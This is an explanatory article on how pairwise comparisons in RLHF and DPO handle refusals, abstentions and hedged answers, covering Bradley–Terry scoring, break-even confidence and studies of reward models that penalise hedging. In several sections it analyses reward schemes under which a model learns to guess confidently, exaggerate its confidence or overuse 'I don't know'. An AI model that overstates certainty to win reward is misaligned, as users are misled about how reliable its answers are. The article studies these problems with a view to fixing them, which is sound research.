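# Can Pairwise Comparisons Express Refusals, Uncertainty and Abstention?

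## What does a pairwise comparison record, and how does it train a model?

Developers first train a large language model to predict the next word across a vast body of text. Given a question, the resulting model may answer it or continue the text in some other way. Further training, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant. Part of post-training relies on human judgment. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make responses like the chosen ones more probable. The best-known version of this procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each judgment is a pairwise comparison, and the person who makes it is called a rater. Raters may be paid annotators or users voting on a website, and some datasets replace them with a second language model, called an LLM judge.

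Sometimes a model's best response is to refuse a dangerous request, say that nobody knows the answer, or give an answer while expressing doubt about it. If models trained on comparisons do this too rarely, there could be three causes, each needing a different fix. The rating form may not let raters express the judgment that such a response is right. Raters may have every option they need and still prefer a confident answer. Or raters may record the judgment accurately, but engineers delete it before training.

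### One prompt, from rater to trained model

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the raw language model on examples of questions with good answers, so that it can respond to instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, a second network that gives any response a numerical score. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce responses that score well.

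For example, the fine-tuned model might receive the prompt "What was Shakespeare doing between 1585 and 1592?" twice. It generates text by sampling from probabilities, so the two responses can differ. Response A states that he was a schoolmaster in Lancashire. Response B states that he may have taught in the country, according to one early story, but that hardly any records of those years survive. A rater reads both and picks A. The dataset then stores the prompt, the text of A labeled "chosen", and the text of B labeled "rejected". It doesn't record why the rater picked A, how close the choice was, or whether the rater knew anything about Shakespeare.

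The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model in which a single numerical output takes the place of the layer that predicts words. Learning scores from choices requires an assumption about how the two are related. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores, the probability that a rater prefers A to B is

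P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares the scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

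Training then minimises a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

Suppose the reward model scores A one point above B. The rater chose A, so the loss is 0.31; it would have been 1.31 if the rater had chosen B. Either way, the update raises the winning response's score relative to the other's, and the more wrong the prediction was, the larger the update. Over many comparisons, the scores come to reflect whatever features tend to win, which may not be the features a careful expert would look for.

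The loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores. Adding ten points to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, so the comparisons alone don't determine which score counts as good enough. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) dealt with this by shifting all scores so that the answers their raters had written averaged zero.

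The last step needs no raters. The language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of the word choices behind high scores. Pushed far enough, this process finds text that scores well and reads badly, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

reward = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)].

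Here x is the prompt, y is the response, π(y|x) is the probability of y given x under the model in training, π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which trained models to summarise Reddit posts, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the model from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the model's outputs close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

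The penalty does little to limit the effect of a bias in the scores. The ideal policy for this objective gives each response its starting probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Ouyang and colleagues used β = 0.02. At that value, if a reward model scored hedged answers a tenth of a point lower, the odds against them under the ideal policy would grow by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. Real training stops short of the ideal policy, but the size of this effect is a reason to take small habits among raters seriously.

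Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced DPO, which uses the same formula to avoid the need for a separate reward model. Since the formula gives the ideal model in terms of the scores, it can be rearranged to give the scores in terms of the model, as β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt, leaving the Bradley–Terry loss with these log-ratios in place of scores. Developers can minimise this loss directly on stored pairs, without reinforcement learning and without sampling new text during training. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, by more where the model had the order wrong. DPO spread quickly among openly released models from late 2023. It does not change what a rater can express, since its input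 is still one winner and one loser.

Post-training now includes much more than these methods. In the September 2026 version of the textbook, Lambert lists preference tuning as one of its three main components, along with instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer. Most preference tuning still uses Bradley–Terry models.

### Why comparisons became standard

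RLHF does not require pairs. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) recount in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that people chose among four completions in the initial work on language models, and that the summarisation research that followed switched to pairs.

Comparisons are useful partly because judging is easier than writing. A person who could not compose a decent sonnet can often tell which of two is better. Giving marks out of ten is also easier than writing, but the argument for using comparisons instead is that people make them more consistently. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games, and asked which clip was better. They write that they chose this method mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

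The team also compared reward models trained on comparisons with ones trained on numerical scores. On the robot tasks, the models trained on comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much. On Atari, neither kind had a consistent advantage. A program with access to the true reward produced both kinds of label, so the result concerns which signal is easier for a network to fit. What the team reports about the consistency of human raters comes from experience, not from this test. The two-second robot clips also contain nothing equivalent to an answer of "I don't know".

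Pairwise data was also efficient to collect. Ouyang and colleagues sped up collection by having raters rank between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, all usable with the Bradley–Terry loss. Once the loss, the software and the datasets were all built around pairs, there was little pressure to collect anything else. Lambert writes in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook that "the pairwise comparison is a convention, not a law", and adds that the alternatives carry a richer signal but are harder to collect and little used.

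### Declining, hedging and failing to choose

Three different things are easy to confuse: a model declining to answer, a model answering with reservations, and a rater not picking a winner.

A model can decline to answer for two reasons. In a refusal, it declines on grounds of safety, ethics or policy. For example, a model asked how to get into a neighbour's phone might respond, "I won't help with that." In an abstention, it declines because it lacks the answer or the question has none. A model asked for the name of Shakespeare's first pet might respond, "I don't know." Both are complete pieces of text, so a rater can compare either with another response and prefer it, and the reward model can give it a high score.

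A hedge does give an answer and states how uncertain it is. Response B above is a hedge because it says he may have been teaching but the evidence is thin. It can win or lose like any other response. If it loses, the dataset does not show whether the rater disliked the doubt, found the sentence clumsy, or believed the story about Lancashire.

When a rater does not choose, the uncertainty is in the rater's judgment and appears in neither text. The rater may lack the training to follow either of two proofs and tell which is sound, find two limericks equally funny, or think two sets of medical advice so bad that picking a "better" one would be misleading. On a form with only two buttons, the rater must skip the item or guess, and a guess is recorded in the same way as a firm preference.

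Fixing one of these problems may not help with another. A "tie" button lets the rater with the limericks report what they think, but it does not by itself raise the score of any "I don't know" response. A dataset could also contain many refusals that won their comparisons, even though its raters had no way to express doubt.

### What became of "tie" and "can't tell"

The early format gave raters four options. In the 2017 experiments, they pressed the left or right arrow key to choose the better clip, up for "tie" and down for "can't tell". Under the instructions, raters were to use "tie" for clips that looked about the same and "can't tell" for clips they did not understand or found hard to evaluate. The instructions for the Atari games also included a request to keep "can't tell" to a minimum.

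Christiano and colleagues stored each judgment as a pair of weights that sum to one. A preference for the left clip became (1, 0), a preference for the right clip (0, 1), and a tie (½, ½). The loss is then

loss = −w₁ log P(1 over 2) − w₂ log P(2 over 1).

For a tie, this is smallest when P is exactly one half, so training on a tie draws the two scores together. The ordinary Bradley–Terry formula can handle this unchanged. The team left "can't tell" comparisons out of the database. This is defensible, because a weight of one half would have taught the reward model that the clips were equally good, which is not what the rater meant. But leaving them out also removed any record of which situations people found impossible to judge. The team did allow for unreliable raters in a cruder way, by assuming a 10% chance that any given response was random.

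A tie can mean that both clips showed success or that both showed failure. In one task the robot had to keep a pendulum upright, and raters were told to expect many ties in which the pendulum had fallen in both clips. The label recorded only that the two clips were equal, so the reward model could learn that a fallen pendulum was bad only from comparisons with other clips.

Later language-model projects collected more detailed judgments than they used in training. Stiennon and colleagues had raters mark their confidence on a nine-point scale, but their loss uses only which summary won. When they tried filtering by confidence, they found that the reward model learned less from less confident labels but was still more accurate with them than without them. They therefore gave unsure choices the same weight as sure ones. Collecting several labels per comparison can in principle recover some of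 the lost information, because minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss gives two summaries equal scores if raters split evenly between them. However, the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that they could cover more comparisons, and their raters agreed with one another only 72% of the time. A visible split would still not have shown whether raters were indifferent, lacked the knowledge to judge, or strongly disagreed.

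InstructGPT's raters filled in an even fuller form. They marked each response from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions such as whether it was inappropriate for a customer assistant, and then ranked the whole set. The interface encouraged ties between responses of similar quality. The form recorded all of these judgments, but the reward model's training used only some of them. Ouyang and colleagues dropped the ties beforehand, although the 2017 method already offered a way to keep them, and the loss contains neither the marks nor the yes-or-no answers. Raters' priorities can also matter independently of the form. For the training data, InstructGPT's team told raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness.

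Datasets that start from separate ratings end up providing much the same information for training. *UltraFeedback* (2023) describes a collection in which each response has its own numerical rating. For training, the higher-rated response in a pair becomes "chosen" and the lower-rated one "rejected", and the loss keeps the difference between their ratings as a margin but not the ratings themselves. On a five-point scale, a pair rated 5 and 4 therefore produces the same label and margin as a pair rated 2 and 1, even if both responses in the second pair were unfit to send to a user.

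The forms used to collect comparisons still vary. Anthropic's early work on its Claude models used an eight-point scale with no midpoint, so raters had to favor one response, while the public voting site Arena has offered a tie button. This difference mostly disappears in training because, according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces the data to chosen and rejected responses for the Bradley–Terry loss and keeps any ratings separately.

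## What can scores learned from comparisons say about declining to answer?

Comparisons can teach a model to decline even when the dataset keeps only winners and losers and discards ties and ratings. Suppose a user asks for the name of Shakespeare's first pet, and a rater compares a response that names a spaniel with one that reads "I don't know; no record of it survives." If the rater picks the second, training with the Bradley–Terry loss raises its score relative to the first. The limits come from which responses the rater sees and what a learned score can mean.

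### A response has to appear before it can win

Developers usually build pairs from the model's own responses. If the model always names a pet, raters choose between answers such as spaniels and parrots, and their votes don't show how they would judge an abstention. More generally, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) guarantee in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training recovers the true preference probabilities, but the guarantee covers only pairs that occur in the data, even when the data are unlimited and fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly.

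The model can infer some preferences that raters never gave by chaining comparisons together. The Bradley–Terry formula turns a preference rate P into a score gap of ln[P/(1 − P)]. If 95% of raters prefer a correct answer to a wrong one, the gap is 2.94, and if 70% prefer an abstention to a wrong answer, the gap is 0.85. The correct answer therefore scores 2.10 higher than the abstention (calculated before rounding), which implies an 89% preference, although no rater compared the two. But the chain needs at least one comparison that includes an abstention. Without one, the network extrapolates the abstention's score on that prompt from other prompts.

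Such extrapolation can go badly. Pukdee and colleagues use the term "connectivity" for how well the compared pairs cover the distinctions that matter when the reward model is in use. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested them all on general instruction-following comparisons from UltraFeedback. Two datasets that emphasise safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, had low connectivity to this test, and models trained on them were 74% and 75% accurate. Training on SHP gave 78%, and training on UltraFeedback's own pairs gave 82%. The experiment did not examine responses that decline separately, so it is only indirect evidence about them, but it gives reason to doubt that a reward model trained on many refusals of dangerous requests will score "I don't know" sensibly on a history question.

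The same problem returns in reinforcement learning, when the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, points out that a model may never produce "I don't know", so training has nothing to reinforce. The formula for the ideal policy doesn't reflect this problem. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, a lead of 0.85 points would multiply the odds of an abstention over a wrong answer by more than 10¹⁸, so almost any starting probability above zero would be enough. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, warns against taking the formula literally, because the probability of a whole response can be extremely small and no algorithm enumerates every response. If a model abstains once in a million attempts and training draws 100,000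 responses, there is a 90% chance that none of them is an abstention.

Goldberg's remedy is to start with supervised training on some examples of "I don't know" and then continue with reinforcement learning. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a similar combination in a talk at Berkeley in April 2023. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he argued that examples can teach a model how to express uncertainty and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so.

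Developers can also write abstentions themselves and add them to the pairs, so this limit comes from data collection, not the comparison format. But Zhao notes that if every rejected response is obviously bad, the data may teach coarse habits of refusal without teaching subtler distinctions about truth. Pukdee and colleagues also warn about making one response in a pair by editing the other, because strong dependence between winner and loser can produce preferences that no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits. A developer who created hedges by adding "probably" to each rejected answer would run into this problem. Each hedge would also be compared only with its own original, so the data wouldn't show directly how it ranks against other responses.

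### The missing zero

The comparisons leave scores free to shift by a constant, and that constant can differ from prompt to prompt. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, then

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x)

fits the comparisons exactly as well, for any function c. In Zhao's words, the zero level is "arbitrary for each prompt". A score of 3 might belong to an excellent answer to one question and to a dreadful answer to another, provided that the alternatives to the dreadful one were worse. No score marks the point below which a response is unfit to give.

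This looks like a serious defect in a method that is supposed to teach models when to decline. For training, it mostly isn't one, because the constant drops out of the ideal policy too. Putting r′ into the formula gives

π′(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp[(r(x, y) + c(x))/β] / Σ π₀(z|x) exp[(r(x, z) + c(x))/β],

where the sum runs over every possible response z. The factor exp[c(x)/β] is the same in every term, so it comes out of the sum and cancels with the one on top. What remains is the original policy. Rafailov and colleagues state this as a lemma.

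The cancellation holds even if the model never reaches the ideal policy. A constant bonus raises the reward for every response to a prompt equally, but the model can't raise the probability of every response at once, because the probabilities must sum to one. So on average, the bonus doesn't push the model in any direction.

So training requires only a comparison between answering and declining, not an absolute measure of whether the answer is acceptable. If the reward model gives the spaniel −4 and "I don't know" −3, training moves probability toward "I don't know", and it would do the same if the scores were 96 and 97. The scale has no reference point of its own, but the declining response provides one as long as the model sometimes produces it.

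The missing zero does matter when a system uses the scores to choose among candidates that don't include declining. In best-of-N, a system generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. If all N name a pet, it returns a made-up pet. In *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, Rho and Lee (2025) found that the number of returned responses below a minimum standard of quality more than doubled as N rose from 1 to 32. They attribute this to hard prompts, where even the best candidate may be bad. Extra samples probably also give the system more chances to find a response whose score overstates its quality. Their solution lets raters reject every response they are shown, which gives the scale a zero.

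Filtering has a similar problem. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that only the gaps between a reward model's scores matter. A rule that discards all training examples scoring below 2 may therefore be strict on one prompt and lax on another. The same applies to a system that passes a question to a human expert whenever its best answer scores low. In practice, one network produces all the scores, so the constants are unlikely to vary wildly between similar prompts, but nothing in the data corrects them when they do. Shifting all the scores by the same amount, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, sets the overall average but doesn't change the differences between prompts.

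One way to make scores comparable across prompts is to ask raters whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) found that such comparisons significantly improved reward models, especially where the responses to any single prompt were too similar. Enough of these comparisons reduce the many unknown constants to one for the whole dataset. They still don't fix a zero, because a rater can think a sonnet is better than a piece of tax advice while thinking both are too poor to send.

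### When does guessing pay?

For a model that can abstain, the gaps between scores determine how sure it should be before it answers. Suppose it has one candidate answer, which is right with probability p. Let r_correct, r_abstain and r_wrong be the scores that the reward model gives to a correct answer, an abstention and a wrong answer. Leaving aside the penalty for drifting from the starting model, answering earns

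p × r_correct + (1 − p) × r_wrong

on average, and abstaining earns r_abstain. Answering earns more when

p > (r_abstain − r_wrong) / (r_correct − r_wrong).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence. It contains only differences, so adding a constant to all three scores doesn't change it. It also stays the same if all three are doubled.

The formula for the ideal policy doesn't contain p because that policy weighs each possible text separately, so for any question it could favour the correct text. A real model can't do this for facts it never learned. It can only learn one tendency for all the questions on which it is about equally unsure, and p is the share of those questions it would get right.

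Now put in some votes. Say that 90% of raters prefer a correct answer to an abstention, and 70% prefer an abstention to a wrong answer. The gaps are ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.20 and ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, so the break-even confidence is

0.85 / (2.20 + 0.85) = 0.28.

The model should guess whenever it is more than 28% sure. About 72% of its answers near that threshold will be wrong, even though its raters prefer honest abstentions to errors by more than two to one. The threshold would rise to 50% only if raters preferred abstentions to errors 90% of the time, the same rate at which they prefer correct answers to abstentions.

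This example assumes that raters mostly recognise a wrong answer. Suppose they often miss the error, so that 60% of them prefer the wrong answer to the abstention. The gap r_abstain − r_wrong is then ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41, and the break-even confidence is −0.41/1.79, or about −0.23. Confidence can't be negative, so guessing always has a higher expected score than abstaining, even when the model is certain to be wrong.

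Raters don't have to be perverse for a wrong answer to score higher than an abstention. Suppose raters who miss the error treat the wrong answer as correct and prefer it to an abstention 90% of the time, while those who notice the error prefer the abstention 70% of the time. If half of the raters miss the error, the wrong answer wins 60% of its comparisons with the abstention. It wins a majority whenever more than a third of them miss it. Some missed errors are to be expected, since raters may not have the information they need to verify a claim, as The Decoder's account of Schulman's talk mentions. How often real raters favour confident errors is an empirical question, but if they do, their votes are recorded accurately in the comparison format, and a more expressive format would record the same mistake.

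A pool that mixes attentive and inattentive raters doesn't fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Pukdee and colleagues show that training then finds the scores whose predictions are closest to the observed preference rates, giving more weight to more common pairs. Suppose that, in the example, attentive raters prefer correct answers to wrong ones 95% of the time, inattentive raters split evenly, and all three kinds of comparison are equally common. The fitted scores would predict that the wrong answer beats the abstention 64% of the time, compared with the 60% that raters reported. The misfit slightly strengthens the preference for wrong answers over abstentions here, but most of that preference comes from the raters.

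### Hedges need sizes as well as an order

A model that can hedge has more than two options, and the reward for a hedge should depend on whether the answer is right. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) sets out the natural order, in which confidence should raise the reward for a correct answer and lower it for a wrong one. Raters who can tell whether an answer is correct could express both preferences with ordinary comparisons.

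However, scores that rank outcomes in the right order can still reward a model for exaggerating its confidence. Suppose each answer comes with a stated confidence c between 0 and 1. One scheme gives c points for a correct answer and −c for a wrong one. A model that is 60% sure then has an expected score of 0.6c − 0.4c = 0.2c, which is highest when it claims to be certain (c = 1). Another scheme gives 1 − (1 − c)² for a correct answer and −c² for a wrong one, and the same model does best by stating its true confidence, c = 0.6. Both schemes rank every possible outcome in the same order. They differ only in the distances between outcomes, and those distances determine whether the model learns to state its true confidence or exaggerate it.

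According to The Decoder, Schulman complained that the reward model OpenAI then used for RLHF predicted which of two answers was better but gave no effective signal of how much better, more informative or more correct it was. It therefore couldn't teach a model precisely when to state something and when to express doubt. Goldberg suggests setting the scores by hand, with a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for an error. He adds that this is hard to get right, and that a model might learn to overuse "I don't know". *TruthRL* (2025) later trained models with explicit rewards, giving abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. With 1 for a correct answer, answering and abstaining have the same expected reward at 50% confidence.

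The complaint is too strong if taken literally. A single comparison contains no information about distance, but a reward model trained on many comparisons does assign distances, which the break-even calculation used. It is harder to tell whether those distances measure the right thing.

### Agreement and stakes

Pukdee and colleagues give a precise account of what the scores measure in the simplest case, where the winning and losing responses to a prompt are statistically independent of each other. The score that fits the data is then

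r(x, y) = ln[p₊(y|x) / p₋(y|x)],

where p₊ is how often response y appears among the winners and p₋ is how often it appears among the losers. A response that is three times as common among the winners scores ln 3, or 1.1. The formula has no term for how much worse off a user would have been with the other response.

This can lead training to favor less important improvements. Suppose that 95% of raters prefer a tidy recipe to a messy one, while only 70% prefer the correct dose of a medicine to a dangerous one, because the rest don't spot the difference. The gap in scores is 2.94 for the recipe and 0.85 for the dose. If a model had to trade improvement on one prompt against the other, it would gain more reward by learning to write tidy recipes.

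The same problem appears in the break-even confidence. Suppose a model should state a dose only when it is at least 90% sure. If raters prefer a correct dose to an abstention 90% of the time, as before, the correct dose scores 2.20 points above the abstention, and the gap between the abstention and a wrong dose must be nine times as large. Raters would need to prefer the abstention to the wrong dose by about 387 million to one. Even a break-even confidence of 75% would require odds of 729 to one. All the raters could believe that a wrong dose is far worse than no dose, but a format that turns votes into score differences has no practical way to represent that view.

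Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm relying solely on comparisons can systematically find the model people would most prefer, because comparisons don't settle trade-offs such as whether to fix a factual error on one prompt or improve the style on another. To measure how much each improvement matters, they collected 25,000 judgments of how much people would be willing to pay for a better response. Models fine-tuned with these judgments were better at prioritising the most important improvements and did better on benchmarks than models trained on comparisons alone.

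Defenders of comparisons argue that agreement among raters can measure the strength of a preference, because people make more mistakes when the options are close. Someone comparing weights by hand will often misjudge whether 100 or 101 grams is heavier, but will almost never be wrong about 100 and 500. If choices between responses work the same way, a lopsided vote is evidence of a large difference in quality. Rho and Lee use a standard version of this idea from economics, in which each response has a fixed value to the rater plus a random error, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve, the Gumbel distribution, the Bradley–Terry formula follows exactly. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) also derives the formula as a special case of a broader model in which quality is uncertain.

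The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it assumes that the errors are about equally large everywhere. An alternative to Bradley–Terry due to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets out for listening tests, makes the dependence explicit:

P(A over B) = Φ[(μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)].

Here μ is a response's average perceived quality, σ is the spread of judgments about it, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like σ(z) in the Bradley–Terry formula. The preference rate depends on the difference in quality divided by the noise. Suppose two medical answers differ by 4 units of quality but are so hard to assess that the noise is also 4. The better one wins 84% of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model would give a score gap of 1.67. If two recipes differ by only 1 unit and the noise is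 0.5, the better one wins 98% of the time, and the score gap would be 3.76. The smaller difference in quality produces a score gap more than twice as large because it is easier to see.

Comparisons alone can't correct for this. Multiplying both the quality differences and the noise on a prompt by ten would leave every preference rate on it unchanged, so you can't tell from the data which prompts have the large differences. Comparisons also help little when raters all agree. If every rater prefers A to B, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between their scores widens, and the gap's final size depends on when training stops and what else limits it. Zhao describes the same tendency in DPO when the labels are nearly unanimous, and notes that a related method, IPO, sets a target for the gap instead. This stops the gap from growing without limit, but the developer chooses the target,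 which is no better a measure of what is at stake.

Uneven noise affects abstentions in particular. Raters need little knowledge to see that a correct, informative answer is more useful than "I don't know", but they may need to check the facts to see that "I don't know" is better than a plausible falsehood. If this extra difficulty makes their choices more random, so that they prefer the abstention to the error 55% of the time instead of 70%, the gap between the two scores shrinks from 0.85 to 0.20. The break-even confidence then falls from 28% to 8%, although a majority of raters still prefer the abstention.

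## Do raters and reward models mark down uncertain answers?

A hedge should cost a model a little when its answer is right and help it when its answer is wrong. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, state this as an ordering that a reward model should follow on any task it is capable of judging:

r(correct) ≥ r(correct, hedged) ≥ r(wrong, hedged) ≥ r(wrong).

Suppose someone asks for the boiling point of ethanol. The best response is 78 °C, stated plainly. "I'm not sure, but I think it's 78 °C" is slightly worse, because it leads the user to check a figure that was right. A hedged wrong figure is worse still, and a wrong figure stated as fact is worst, because it gives the user no reason to check.

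This ordering is necessary for calibration but not sufficient, because calibration also depends on the gaps between the outcomes' scores. If a scorer rates plain answers above hedged ones whether they are right or wrong, hedging always lowers the score. A model trained on such scores can be expected to stop hedging, even on answers that are almost certainly wrong.

### What seven words cost

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three belong to the Skywork V2 series, one of which led the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models. One comes from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth is an older model, based on the DeBERTa network, that the OpenAssistant project released in 2023. The questions came from four multiple-choice collections covering school mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer was written both plainly ("The answer is …") and with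 a hedge ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …"), which added seven words.

When neither answer was hedged, the reward models scored the correct one above the wrong one about 66% of the time on average. Hedging only the correct answer lowered that average by 22.6 percentage points, to 44%. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

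A hedged right answer ranks below a confident wrong one when the penalty for hedging is larger than the score gap between the right answer and the wrong one. That gap tends to be wide on easy questions, so hedging doesn't change the ranking. It is narrow on hard questions, where a language model has most reason to hedge.

Hedging also failed to help most wrong answers. It raised their scores in only 17% of cases, although the ordering always ranks a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated plainly. This percentage is weak evidence of the penalty's size, because even a tiny penalty decides a comparison between otherwise identical texts. The 22.6-point drop is better evidence, because there the penalty had to outweigh a difference in correctness.

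The penalty also depended only weakly on whether the reward model could answer the question. It scored the plain correct answer above the hedged one 92% of the time when it ranked the plain answers correctly, as it should, but also 81% of the time when it ranked them wrongly. In one clear exception, the Allen Institute's model scored hedged wrong answers above plain wrong ones 63% of the time on PlausibleQA, a set of questions with plausible wrong options. Learning from preferences therefore doesn't inevitably produce the bias.

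Length explains little of this. The four newer models do mark down long answers, perhaps because their developers overcorrected for an earlier bias towards them. But when Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions to maths problems with about 300 words, the accuracy of the three Skywork models fell by 8 to 14 points, compared with 23 to 31 points for seven words of doubt.

The tests used only short answers to multiple-choice questions and one hedging template. The team did not train a language model on the resulting scores to see whether it would stop hedging.

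### Taking the hedge out of the score

A reward model converts a response into a long list of numbers, its activation h, and usually computes the score as a weighted sum of that list. Fein and colleagues ran hedged and plain versions of the same answers through each reward model and subtracted the average activation of the plain group from that of the hedged group. Scaled to length one, the result is a direction p along which the two groups differ. They then removed that direction from every activation before the final sum:

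h_corrected = h − α(p · h)p.

With α = 1, nothing along p remains, so two responses that differ only along p receive the same score. The method needed 500 to about 1,200 examples per question set and no retraining.

The correction removed nearly all of the loss in accuracy. Afterwards, each model's average penalty for hedging a correct answer was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. The averages across the five models and four question sets changed as follows.

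| How often the first answer outscored the second | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged correct over plain wrong | 44% | 66% |
| Hedged wrong over plain wrong | 17% | 60% |
| Plain correct over hedged correct, where the reward model ranked the answers correctly | 92% | 65% |
| Plain correct over hedged correct, where it ranked them wrongly | 81% | 40% |

Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%, so the removed direction had done little to help the reward models rank ordinary responses. When the original and corrected scores disagreed about which of these responses was better, an LLM judge rated the corrected model's choices as expressing more uncertainty, so the correction carried over to ordinary responses too.

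Still, the correction mostly makes the scores neutral about hedges, which falls short of the ordering. Plain errors still beat hedged ones 40% of the time. Plain correct answers now beat hedged correct ones 65% of the time, down from 92%, so they have lost part of an advantage they deserve. The main gain is that how a hedge is scored now depends much more on how well the reward model can distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

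A second test shows that removing a direction completely can go too far. Fein and colleagues added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to each answer, then measured the correlation between the label the reward model scored highest and whether the model had the question right (1 would be perfect). The original models ranged from 0.00 to 0.35. Fully removing the direction for stated confidence raised one Skywork model from 0.18 to 0.39, but it cut another from 0.35 to 0.13 and the Allen Institute's from 0.27 to 0.10. At half strength (α = 0.5), the correlation didn't fall for either of those two, and the Allen Institute's model rose to 0.33. In these models, the direction evidently contained useful information as well as bias.

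### Retraining the scorer, or adjusting its scores

The test with confidence labels adapts one from *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which took pairs from the first version of RewardBench and added a line stating a random confidence, from 7 to 10 for high and from 0 to 3 for low. When the same response appeared with each label, the models consistently scored the high-confidence version higher, whether the response was originally the chosen or the rejected one. One of the models had been trained with DPO, so doing without a separate reward model does not avoid the bias.

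They proposed two remedies, named after PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that they used. PPO-M retrains the reward model on new pairs. Each response appears once with high confidence (h) and once with low (l), and the loss is

−log σ[r(chosen, h) − r(chosen, l)] − log σ[r(rejected, l) − r(rejected, h)].

This applies the Bradley–Terry loss twice. It trains the reward model to score a good response higher when it comes with high confidence, and a bad response higher when it comes with low confidence. Raters don't have to make new judgments, because the existing labels determine which response counts as good. But "chosen" only means better than the alternative. If both answers are wrong, these pairs train the reward model to score the less bad one higher for sounding sure. Leng and colleagues reduced this risk by keeping only pairs with a large difference in quality.

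PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning. It strips out the confidence statement, obtains a score r̂ for the rest of the response, and compares it with a running average r̄ of recent scores. The reward is then

r = r̂ + 2(r̂ − r̄)(s − 0.5),

where s is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 3 earns 4.6 if the model claims 90% confidence and 1.4 if it claims 10%. A response that scores −1 earns −2.6 and 0.6 respectively. The ranking of outcomes is sensible, but like the scheme that gives c points for a right answer and −c for a wrong one, this reward favours exaggeration. A model does best by claiming certainty if it expects an above-average score, and no confidence at all if it expects a below-average one. The method also treats scores for different prompts as comparable, which comparisons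 on single prompts don't guarantee.

Even so, both methods reduced calibration error, the average gap between how sure a model said it was and how often it was right. When Leng and colleagues had Llama 3 8B answer CommonsenseQA questions directly, the error was 0.173 with ordinary RLHF, 0.121 with PPO-M and 0.046 with PPO-C. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, hardly changed, at 8.00 for ordinary RLHF, 8.05 for PPO-M and 7.87 for PPO-C.

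The gains from PPO-C were smaller where the model was weakest. When it answered maths problems without writing out its working, it got only about one in ten right, and its calibration error was 0.88 after ordinary RLHF and still 0.80 after PPO-C. The results also complicate the claim that RLHF causes overconfidence. Models stated higher confidence after RLHF, but for Llama's direct answers, ordinary RLHF reduced calibration error on four of the six test sets, partly because accuracy also rose.

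### Do raters dislike doubt?

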